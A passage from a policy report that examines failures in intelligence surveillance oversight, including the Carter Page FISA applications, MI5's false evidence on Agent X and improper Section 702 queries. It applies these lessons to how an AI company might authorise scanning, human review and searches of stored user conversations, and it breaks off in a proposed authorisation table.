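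Written reasons let someone else check how a decision was made. At the FISC, a judge who means to refuse a final application has to prepare a statement of reasons, while approving an ordinary one can mean signing the order that the government drafted. This makes approval easier for a busy judge. The court keeps its staff's written analysis and the judge's notes so that a judge considering a renewal can see what troubled an earlier one. An inspector with access to those files could learn far more from them than from the published totals. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner has to give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so approving a request doesn't avoid that work.

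None of these measures shows whether the authoriser made the right decision. To check that, inspectors have to look for **errors after approval** by comparing a random sample of approved applications with the evidence in the agency's files. The sample has to be random because inspectors can't tell how common errors are if they look only at cases that have already caused a scandal, such as the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

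In ordinary courts, a defendant can challenge a wiretap before trial, which provides a partial check. Clarke notes that this check is largely missing for the FISC. It is also weak for search warrants, because American courts often admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, and people who are searched but never charged have no trial at which to challenge the warrant. The law requires the FISC's annual statistics, listed in Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, to cover applications, outcomes and appointments of outside lawyers. It does not require a count of approved applications that turned out to contain errors.

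IPCO comes closer to this kind of checking, since it both approves warrants and later inspects the agencies that used them. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, the commissioner, Brian Leveson, praised the authorities' "generally strong culture of compliance". If he is right, that would be a good reason for a low refusal rate. But if IPCO finds a serious fault in a warrant, that may mean one of its own commissioners should not have approved it, so someone outside IPCO ought to check a sample of warrants.

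The most direct test would be to send authorisers deliberately defective applications and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of imaginary weapons onto their X-ray screens. A test application might give the wrong address, rely on outdated evidence, or name someone whom no evidence connects to the offence. The authorisers would have to agree to the scheme without knowing which applications were tests, and an independent official would have to stop any approved test before anybody acted on it.

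Fifty tests would be enough to reveal a serious problem. If reviewers caught all 50 defects, one could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 6% of defects of that kind. If they missed ten, the best estimate would be that they miss one in five, which would be a serious failing whatever their approval rate. The tests would add very little work for Utah's judges, who handle more than 10,000 applications a year. The FISC would have had about one test for every five real applications in 2025, so it might be better to spread its tests over several years.

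The tests would have to include two kinds of defect. The first, such as a wrong address or a missing link, is visible to anyone who reads the application carefully, and Utah's judges could catch more of these by slowing down. The second is the omission of a fact that would have changed the judge's mind, which makes an application false even though it seems clear and complete. To catch that, the reviewer has to ask for the underlying file, so a fair test would need to include the missing fact in that file.

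## Why have authorisers missed false or incomplete applications?

Missing facts are hard to catch in a one-sided hearing, and the government's own lawyer may not know about them. The judge therefore depends on the candour of the investigators, who want the application approved.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI suspected Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, of working secretly with the Russian government. Between October 2016 and June 2017 it applied four times to put him under surveillance, and a different FISC judge approved each application.

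The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later examined all four applications. DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire* (2019) identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven of them in the first application. The renewals repeated those seven and added ten more.

In its applications, the FBI treated Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as evidence against him. It left out that another American agency had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told that agency about contacts with Russian officers, including one the FBI was now citing. Before the last renewal, an FBI agent asked whether Page had been a source for that agency. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to say that Page had not been. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 and received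 probation.

Much of the case rested on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had paid for. The FBI told the court that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". This overstated his record, and the agent who handled Steele had never approved the description. *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (emptywheel, 2021) also identifies this failure. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports. In the last two renewal applications, the FBI told the court that this source had been truthful and cooperative, but did not mention the contradictions.

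Many officials had cleared each application before it reached a judge. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the usual process. Supervisors and lawyers in the FBI field office approve the agent's request, and then unit chiefs, section chiefs and lawyers at headquarters approve it. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application with the agent, and a supervisor reviews it. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy approves it.

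Almost everyone who approves an application relies on the same investigators for the facts. In the Page case, the investigators failed to tell Justice Department officials about significant information, much of which undercut the application, according to the 2019 review as quoted by National Review. Another signature would have made very little difference, because the additional signer would have read the same incomplete account.

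The Inspector General found no evidence that the FBI had opened the wider investigation for political reasons. But he called the explanations for the errors "unsatisfactory across the board" and could not tell whether the cause was gross negligence or intentional misconduct, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds ‘significant lapse’ in how FBI follows important FISA evidence*. The cause matters for reform because a checklist can help prevent careless errors but does much less to stop intentional misconduct.

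The court reacted strongly once it learned of the errors. In December 2019 its presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, publicly ordered the government to explain how it would make future applications reliable. Early in 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, to assess the government's answer. It also barred officials under disciplinary review for their work on such applications from preparing new ones. The Justice Department conceded that the last two Page applications had lacked enough evidence.

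All of this began with a national political controversy over Page's case, not with the court's own scrutiny. The controversy led to an investigation that hardly any other target of secret surveillance can expect.

### The audit of 29 other applications

The FBI already had a procedure that should have caught some of these errors. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about mistakes in 75 applications, and the FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures. They require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in the application, and a supervisor to check the file and sign a form.

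To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the Inspector General's staff examined 29 applications that the court had approved between the 2015 and 2019 fiscal years. All concerned "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents. The staff chose the 29 from more than 700 that eight FBI field offices had submitted, aiming for a realistic mix of terrorism and espionage cases. Because they didn't choose at random, the sample's error rate can't simply be extended to all applications.

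The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the 29 applications. When the interim results came out, Setzer (2020) reported in *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications* that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or inadequately supported facts. The department then reported 209 errors to the court, roughly seven per application, and rated four of them material, meaning important enough to bear on the court's decision. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere.

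The FBI also inventoried its Woods files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. At least 183 files were missing, destroyed or incomplete, which is under 3%, compared with 14% missing in the sample. The sample may have included offices with unusually poor record-keeping, or the FBI may have applied a looser standard in its inventory.

The department argued that the errors hardly mattered, saying publicly in 2020 that all 29 applications still contained enough evidence for surveillance. If fewer than 2% of the errors were material, most were presumably minor, such as wrong dates or loose paraphrases. DOJ OIG objected that the department and the FBI had failed, in some public statements, to recognise the risks of such widespread non-compliance, and that some field staff had also played it down.

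There are better reasons to doubt the reassuring figure. The Inspector General made no judgement about which errors were material, so the department decided that for itself. A Woods file is also a poor place to look for omissions, because it contains support for what the agent wrote, and a fact that the agent left out needs no document. An application could pass this check perfectly and still omit that the target had been helping another agency. The audit is good evidence that the FBI neglected a basic safeguard, but it can't show how many other applications were misleading in the way Page's were.

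The FBI accepted the interim findings and said corrective steps its director had already ordered would address them, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. The FBI and the Justice Department later agreed to all ten recommendations in the full audit. The Inspector General closed five of the recommendations immediately because of policy changes that took effect in July 2021.

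### MI5's false evidence about Agent X

The American judges did not know what to ask about Page. Lawyers and inspectors in Britain asked the right question about an MI5 agent, but MI5 gave them a false answer.

The case concerned evidence in court rather than a warrant. In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, now known as X. MI5's head of communications told him by phone that X was an MI5 agent, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a story. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is an agent.

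In January 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from broadcasting a programme about X. A senior officer, Witness A, stated that MI5 had kept to its policy in the 2020 conversations. De Simone told the court that this account differed from his recollection in various respects. Part of the case was heard in secret, so the court had appointed special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded side. They asked for MI5's notes of the conversations and then sent 11 further questions.

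MI5 replied that no notes had ever existed, that it had no policy of recording every call with journalists, and that it would have recorded any departure from its policy. In *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, three High Court judges (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) found the first answer almost certainly false and the second false. With the third, MI5 used the absence of a record as proof that nothing had happened. De Simone could have contradicted all this, but the rules of the secret procedure prevented him from seeing the exchange.

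MI5's inspectors at IPCO came even closer to the truth. In August 2022 they found a written record authorising the disclosure to the BBC, and their draft report concluded that it had taken place. MI5 denied it. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* revealed that in December 2023 the commissioner, Brian Leveson, wrote back that his office was entitled to infer that MI5 had told the BBC. MI5 denied it again, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report in March 2024. The report also misread De Simone's witness statement as supporting MI5, and IPCO acknowledged that this mistake came from its own interpretation.

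Meanwhile X's former partner, known as Beth, was suing MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In June 2024 the tribunal let MI5 keep X's status officially secret, partly because it believed MI5 had made great efforts to uphold its policy.

De Simone had recorded one of the calls. When he told MI5 in November 2024 that he planned to report the false evidence, government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole account. The following month the lawyers listened to the recording at the BBC. MI5 apologised to the court in January 2025.

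MI5's first explanations were also unreliable. An internal inquiry and an outside review by Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service, both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither had asked De Simone what he remembered or what other records he held. He had evidence of nine calls, some lasting 40 minutes or more. Carr and colleagues refused to rely on either inquiry and recommended a new one under IPCO, although MI5 had misled IPCO as well.

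The new inquiry, led by the retired judge John Goldring, reported in July 2026 and was much harsher. The officer who spoke to De Simone had known throughout what he had done, and so had others in MI5, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Goldring found that the officer had lacked proper authorisation. The inquiry also found that MI5's officers had breached their duty of candour, the obligation to give a court all the relevant facts, and that its lawyers had never explained that duty to the people supplying the evidence. Goldring described one senior officer's repeated statements as "lies", according to Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026).

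In November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, but left open the possibility that police could pass evidence to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The judges thought a fine would take money from counter-terrorism and that a contempt hearing was a poor way to test disputed findings. Green, in *Spies and judges*, accepts that the dispute over the findings complicated matters but finds the argument about money unconvincing, since courts fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He also doubts that prosecutors will act after a court has found no public interest in doing so. If he is right, officers have little reason to fear being punished for misleading a court.

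### What the reforms can catch

The most discussed American reform is the FISC's use of outside lawyers, or amici. In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique in a case where it had appointed an amicus, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which released a redacted opinion that July. The law requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" under surveillance, such as a phone line or email account. The court found that the FBI had not established probable cause.

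That was close review, which the perfect approval rate for final applications in 2025 doesn't show. It is hard to say how much the amicus contributed, since the judge might have reached the same result alone. But the problem was apparently visible in what the government had told the court, and an amicus is well placed to argue that disclosed facts don't meet the legal test. The amici whom the court appointed in July 2024 were similarly well placed, since ODNI says they had to consider whether new limits on FBI queries covered information collected under older approvals.

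An amicus would probably have been much less use to Page. His case depended on facts rather than a new point of law, and an amicus sees the application and whatever else the court considers relevant but has no general right to search the FBI's files. The special advocates in the MI5 case were motivated to oppose MI5 and asked excellent questions, but they made no progress without a source of facts that MI5 did not control.

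Accuracy certificates and duties to disclose contrary facts address omissions more directly. After the Page case, the FBI expanded the forms that agents sign. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 then wrote a similar duty into law, requiring certification that the government's lawyers know of any information that might reasonably call the application into question. This makes it harder for an agent to excuse an omission by saying that nobody asked. However, the agent still decides what counts as contrary information, and discloses it first to a colleague at the Justice Department rather than to the judge. A certificate also covers only what the person signing knows and is willing to admit. Witness A's statement, for example, was false even though it carried a formal declaration of truth.

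File reviews avoid that weakness if the reviewer can read beyond the documents the agent selected. The Justice Department added "completeness" reviews, in which reviewers search the case file for facts the application should have included. It also stopped telling field offices in advance which applications it would check. These are probably the most useful changes, because they would have had a fair chance of catching the omissions about Page. But the reviews usually take place after the surveillance has begun, and there seems to be no published error rate since the reforms to compare with the 209 errors in the audit.

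The 2024 Act also changed the court's procedures. Lawyers designated by the court must give the judge a written analysis of the weaknesses in any application for electronic surveillance of a US person. This formalises what the court's staff often did already. Where practicable, the judge who granted the first order must also hear the renewal. In Page's case, a returning judge might have noticed that the FBI had interviewed Steele's main source but had not changed its account. The Act also confirmed the court's power to punish contempt, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must now publish each use of that power.

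Britain's changes are newer. Carr and colleagues said an official who gives evidence for an agency must name the people who supplied the information and explain what independent checks, if any, the official made. If Witness A had done this, the court would have known that the crucial claim came from one man's memory of unrecorded calls. MI5 has begun a change programme that IPCO will inspect, and the Home Secretary promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi*). It is too early to tell whether officers have become more candid.

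### When a company's reviewer sees only an excerpt

An AI company could create the same weakness without anyone lying, because software that selects passages for looking dangerous will tend to leave out the innocent explanation. Suppose the software flags the microbiology student, and the detection team sends a reviewer two of her messages with a risk score of 0.97. Both messages are genuine, so a check like the Woods Procedures would not reveal a problem. But the software left out an earlier message in which she mentioned her seminar, because that message had not raised the score.

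The score can make matters worse because it looks like a second piece of evidence, although the software may have calculated it from the same two messages. If the reviewer then asks a manager to approve an account search, the manager may treat the excerpt, the score and the reviewer's concern as three separate pieces of evidence that agree, even though they all come from one selection of messages.

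A company has a big advantage over the judges in the MI5 case because it holds a complete record of what the user and the model wrote. The reviewer could open the whole flagged conversation and find the mention of the seminar in a minute or two. This would expose more of the student's writing, but it is far less intrusive than searching her account and might make that search unnecessary. If the search is still needed, a second employee or another model could look through the rest of the account for innocent explanations and pass on only the relevant parts. The company could also ask the student, though asking would warn a real attacker.

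Selective excerpts can also hide danger. A team with a long backlog, or one reluctant to lose a valuable customer, might send only the reassuring half of a conversation, and the reviewer could not tell. The company could test for both problems by giving a second reviewer the full conversation in a random sample of cases, including some the team had dismissed. If the second reviewer often reached a different decision, the excerpts would be unsafe to rely on, even if each one was accurate.

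## How has lawfully collected data been misused?

An agency can collect messages with legal approval and still misuse them. Staff may search them for people they shouldn't, keep them too long or use them to check up on a former girlfriend. AI companies run the same risks because they hold their users' conversations.

### How Section 702 reaches Americans' messages

Section 702 lets American intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, under rules the FISC approves once a year. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025.

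When an American emails one of those targets, the agency gets her message too. The law forbids the agencies to target her, but once her message is in the database, FBI staff can search for it by her name, phone number or email address without a warrant. A query must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to do so, and rest on specific facts suggesting it will succeed.

The FBI receives only the messages of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025, those were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

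### Searches for protesters, donors and officials

Overseers found no significant problems with the FBI's queries in the programme's first years. From about 2016 they found a sharp rise in improper queries and traced many of them to staff who had fundamentally misunderstood the standard, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the FISC ruled that the FBI's querying procedures, as staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment.

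The violations continued for years after that ruling. FBI staff searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of mid-2020. They also ran more than 20,000 queries on people affiliated with groups suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Justice Department later decided that those searches had been unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper queries, according to press reports on a FISC opinion released in 2023.

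Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for a warrant requirement, adds members of Congress, journalists and political commentators to the list. It also reports that an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the theory that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign. The Justice Department found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the search terms.

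The FBI's software made such mistakes easy. Staff often searched several databases at once through a system that included the Section 702 messages unless they opted out. An employee working on an ordinary case could therefore search intercepted messages without meaning to. The batch job feature let staff search thousands of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

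### What the reforms changed

The FBI began requiring written reasons for queries about US persons in 2019. In the summer of 2021 it reversed the default, so staff had to opt in before a search would include Section 702 messages. It also began requiring lawyers to approve the largest batch jobs and senior staff to approve sensitive queries, such as those about politicians or religious groups. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence.

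These changes did not stop every improper search. In October 2022 an FBI employee ran a search on a state judge who had complained to the Bureau about alleged civil rights violations by a local police chief.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote many of the FBI's changes into law and added others. A supervisor or lawyer must approve every query about a US person in advance, and a lawyer must approve every batch job. The Justice Department must audit each US person query within 180 days. The Act also bars most queries made only to find evidence of a crime.

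In the year after the Act passed, 98.66% of audited queries complied with the rules, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report that the board did not vote on. At the 2025 query volume, that rate would mean about 100 violations a year. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors, but it relied on the Justice Department's audits and did not check individual queries itself.

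Several officials told the Inspector General they were worried that the reforms were leading staff to avoid searches they ought to run. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports anecdotal evidence that some staff now read through Section 702 messages by hand instead of searching them. That is slow, and it is probably worse for privacy because someone reading by hand sees many messages that a narrow search would not have returned.

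### Why the number of queries fell

The government has published several counts of FBI queries about US persons, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Year to 30 November | Queries about US persons | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Every query, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every query, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
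| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

The largest fall in queries followed the change of default in 2021. Part of it was a one-off, because about 1.9 million of that year's queries came from an investigation into foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure. Without those, the number still fell by about 86%. This is good evidence that the new default and the other changes of that period together reduced queries, though it doesn't show how much each contributed.

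Counting rules explain why 2022 has two totals, but not the 90% fall between 2023 and 2024, because the FBI used the same method in both years. The rules also make the figures a poor guide to how many people the FBI searched for. One person may account for ten search terms, such as a passport number and several email addresses, and a batch job with one American and 49 foreigners counts as 50 queries about US persons.

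Officials attributed the 2024 fall largely to tighter rules, including the need to enter a justification, according to the Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025). But the FBI had required written reasons since 2019, and the Act of 2024 came too late to explain most of the fall. At the 2023 pace, staff would have used about 22,000 search terms between December 2023 and the Act's passage in April, yet they used only 5,518 in the whole reporting year. The FISC had already remarked on a "striking" decline about two weeks before the Act passed. The penalties introduced in 2023 fit the timing better. Nobody in the Justice Department or the FBI has studied the causes systematically.

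The 2024 count is also incomplete because the FBI left out searches made with a filtering tool. The tool let staff search Section 702 messages without a written reason, prior approval or an audit. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress that the number of these searches and the rate of violations remain unknown. Justice Department officials learned of the tool in August 2024, and the department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

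These missing searches could account for much of the fall only if staff used the tool far more in 2024 than in 2023, and no public evidence shows whether they did. The count rose by 34% in 2025, after the tool was gone. Some searches may have moved back into the official system, but a change in the FBI's cases could also explain the rise. The Record reported that the FBI's letter to Congress gave no reason for it. Sensitive queries rose much faster, from 227 to 839.

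The 2025 figures may have gaps too. The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the FISC objected in a March 2026 ruling to filter tools at the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The ruling was still secret in June, when Senator Ron Wyden (2026) told colleagues that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The Daily Caller News Foundation, which also relied on the New York Times, reports that the government is appealing the limits on the tools.

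Disagreement about what counts as a query may be part of the problem. Filtering a list of messages to those involving one American reveals much the same information as searching for her name. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes earlier disputes over such definitions between FBI and Justice Department lawyers. Those disputes, together with poor communication, delayed reports of violations to the court.

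### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress put the decision off until June and then failed to agree, so the law lapsed on 12 June. Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

Collection continued because the FISC had approved the programme for another year in March, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The agencies can therefore go on collecting until March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, they will generally need a separate court order for each target.

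In November 2026 intelligence officials asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected to that route and asked for a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### MI5's failure to delete

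In Britain, MI5 broke the rules on storing intercepted communications. The law allows the agency to collect communications under a warrant only if it has proper arrangements to limit copying and access and to delete material it no longer needs. For years, MI5 kept intercepted material in computer systems where it could not be sure it was meeting these requirements.

People at MI5 knew of serious problems with how the agency handled data collected under warrants long before they told anyone outside. Meanwhile, the agency kept applying for warrants and giving assurances that it handled the data properly. It informed its inspectors at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office only in early 2019. Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, concluded that MI5's assurances to his judges could not be reconciled with what it had long known. He put its use of the data under what amounted to "special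 measures".

Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In January 2023 it ruled that MI5 had held material unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019. It also ruled against the Home Office, because from December 2016 ministers had seen signs of trouble but kept approving warrants without making adequate enquiries.

The tribunal declared that MI5 and the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully, but it did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the material, because it thought that could damage national security. The people whose messages MI5 had kept too long therefore gained almost nothing from the ruling.

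A judge who approves a warrant can read the deletion policy but can't see whether the data is deleted as the policy requires. An AI company could likewise break its own policy if its reviewers copied flagged conversations into a shared folder that the deletion software did not reach. Its published retention limit of 30 days or two years would then be false, even if nobody had meant to deceive users.

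### Employees who look up people they know

Some people with access to lawfully collected data have misused it for personal reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since 2003, several of which involved partners or former partners. One employee suspected her husband of an affair and monitored a foreign phone number she had found in his phone. On his first day with access to the system, a member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

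An audit caught that man within four days. Some of the other cases were discovered only because the employee confessed, sometimes years later, so the true number could be well above 12. Even so, 12 cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff.

Technology companies have had similar cases:

- **Google** dismissed an engineer, David Barksdale, in 2010 for breaking its privacy rules. According to Gawker, which broke the story, he had looked into the accounts of several teenagers he knew and had taken a boy's call logs to find out the name of his girlfriend.
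- **Ring**, Amazon's home camera company, had an employee who watched thousands of private videos from at least 81 women in 2017, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission. A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring later agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case, which covered other security failures too.
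- **Twitter** employed two men whom American prosecutors accused of passing users' details to Saudi Arabia. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 and then fled the country. A jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

There appears to be no widely reported case of an AI company's employee reading users' chats for personal reasons or for a foreign government. This is weak reassurance, because the companies publish so little about staff access that outsiders might never hear of such a case. The temptation to look is at least as strong as it was at Ring or Google, since someone's chats may contain a diagnosis, a confession or an account of their marriage.

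Vetting reviewers is of limited help, because all these people had passed whatever checks their employers made. Ring's experience also shows the limits of relying on colleagues to notice misuse. It would be better to compare each employee's searches with their assigned cases and ask about any that don't match. The Twitter case is a reason to watch for an unusual number of searches as well, because someone collecting names for a government may look up thousands of strangers.

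### Why a later search needs its own permission

The government's main argument against requiring warrants for Section 702 queries is that a query collects nothing new and only helps an analyst find the relevant messages among those the agency already holds lawfully.

However, when the FISC approved the rules for collecting foreigners' messages, nobody had to produce any evidence about the American who wrote to them. She was a bystander to that collection, but she becomes the subject of a search when an analyst types in her name.

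A federal district court in New York accepted this reasoning in *United States v. Hasbajrami*. It held that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 messages for a US person, even when it intercepted them lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because officials had relied in good faith on the rules at the time. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has urged the federal appeals court to uphold the warrant requirement.

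A warrant requirement would cause difficulties in some cases. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as a possible victim of a foreign cyber attack. A judge could hardly find probable cause against a victim. Congress could deal with many of these cases by exempting emergencies and searches the person agrees to. Over half of the year's search terms concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and the case for requiring a warrant is much stronger for those searches.

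An AI company's right to store a conversation leaves the same question open. The company keeps the microbiology student's chats so she can return to them, and it scans them for signs of a weapon. Neither purpose covers an employee searching for her name because she criticised the company online, or a manager trying to find out which users are talking to a journalist.

A company could copy the FBI's most useful reforms at little cost. It could exclude users' conversations from its general search tools unless an employee opted in and gave a reason, and it could require a second person to approve any search for a list of names. Its log would also have to record filters and any questions staff put to an AI assistant about the stored conversations. Otherwise, staff could find out the same things about the student without running what the company calls a search.

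## Who should authorise scanning and human reading?

No judge or board could approve every scan. On the invented service with 100 million conversations a day, the two filters still leave about 1,000 flags a day. That is 7,000 a week, some 70 times the weekly caseload of the Dutch TIB. Outsiders can look closely at perhaps a hundred decisions a week, so someone has to choose which ones they review.

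### Approving a programme or a person

Intelligence agencies faced the same problem and moved authorisation from individual targets to broader categories. Under Section 702, the US Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify, for up to a year at a time, the categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies will collect, and the FISC reviews these certifications instead of the targets. In 2025 there were about 350,000 targets and 257 draft applications about particular targets, so nearly all the surveillance the court permitted was of people whom no judge had considered.

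British bulk warrants, which go through the double lock, work similarly but with more control over purposes. Each warrant specifies "operational purposes", the reasons for which analysts may examine what the agency collects. The agency heads keep a master list of these purposes and need a minister's approval to add one. A parliamentary committee receives the list every three months, and the prime minister reviews it at least once a year, as the European Court of Human Rights noted.

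The UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) requires a commissioner considering a warrant for bulk communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when) to review each specified purpose and whether the warrant as a whole is necessary and proportionate. The same warrant covers both obtaining the data and selecting records to examine, according to the British government's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice (accessible)* (2025). Analysts generally don't have to go back to the commissioner to look at one person's records.

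A judge who reviews the whole programme can ask questions that don't apply to a single case, such as how many innocent people a search catches for each useful message it finds. If the judge saw only the microbiology student's flag, the judge could not know that the same rules had caught 999 other conversations that day. Approving the programme, however, would not tell the judge anything about the student herself.

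Some critics think this gap rules out bulk approval. Open Rights Group's *Response to consultation on the Investigatory Powers Act Codes of Practice* quotes the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who concluded that international law forbids mass secret surveillance because nobody can weigh its necessity and proportionality for each individual. The disagreement depends on when the serious intrusion happens. If software scanning a message is already a serious intrusion, no bulk approval can be good enough, and the company should build a service whose conversations it can't read. If the serious intrusion happens mainly when a person starts reading, bulk approval may be enough for the scan, as long as someone considers the individual before the reading goes very far.

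### The two European rulings of May 2021

The European judges took the second view. In *Big Brother Watch* and a Swedish case, both decided on 25 May 2021, they accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required what they called "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, when the agency defines its purpose and scope. An independent authority must then supervise each stage, using detailed records that the agency keeps. Finally, people who suspect that an agency has intercepted their messages must be able to complain to an independent body that can give reasoned, binding decisions.

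Search terms caused the most difficulty. The British and Dutch governments argued that having to explain them in advance would seriously restrict bulk interception, and a British tribunal had called such a requirement "entirely unrealistic". The European Court of Human Rights partly agreed, so it required advance approval only for categories of search terms, with separate internal sign-off for any term tied to an identifiable person.

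The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Britain's old interception system in *UK surveillance regime* (2021). Ministers issued the warrants alone, applications didn't state the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a known person's email address without anyone else approving it first. Analysts did record a reason for every term, partly by choosing text from a drop-down menu, and the inspector who read these records was impressed. The judges still wanted someone to check the reason before the search. They also criticised the ministers' certificates, which limited what analysts could read, because some were as broad as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

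The judges did not criticise British supervision. In 2016 inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year, and interviewed the staff who used them.

Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, needs a permit from a special court for every mission. The application must specify the communication routes the agency wants to tap and the search terms, or at least their categories. A privacy representative, who is a lawyer or a serving or former judge, reads the whole file and can argue against the request. The representative represents the public interest, not the people whose messages the agency might read. Search terms tied directly to a person must be of "exceptional importance".

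In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights called the Swedish court's review a significant safeguard, but doubted how well that court could weigh a request containing several thousand terms or strings of numbers. The European judges ruled against Sweden by 15 votes to 2, partly because Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data and did not require the FRA to consider privacy before sending intelligence abroad. They also faulted the complaints process, because the inspectorate that investigated complaints also supervised the FRA's daily work and could end up judging its own decisions. It told complainants only that it had looked into the matter.

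Good inspectors therefore did not make up for Britain's lack of an approver, nor did a good permit court make up for Sweden's weak complaints system. These requirements are a minimum, and three of the judges wrote separately that the court should have set stricter ones.

### A graded scheme for an AI company

The scheme in the table is this report's own. It applies the European pattern to monitoring for catastrophic misuse, and its time limits are judgements that could change with experience.

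The scheme needs an outside panel and an internal approver. Like the TIB, the panel would have two legal members and one technical member. A privacy representative would argue against requests, as in the Swedish model. The internal approver would work for the company, but outside the teams that detect and review misuse.

| Step | Who decides | Standard | Written record | In an emergency | Permission ends |
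|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detection rule | Panel approves the category; internal approver approves each rule within it | The rule fits the category, and a test shows an acceptable number of false positives | Text of the rule, test results, expected flags a day | Company switches it on; approver decides within 24 hours | After six months |
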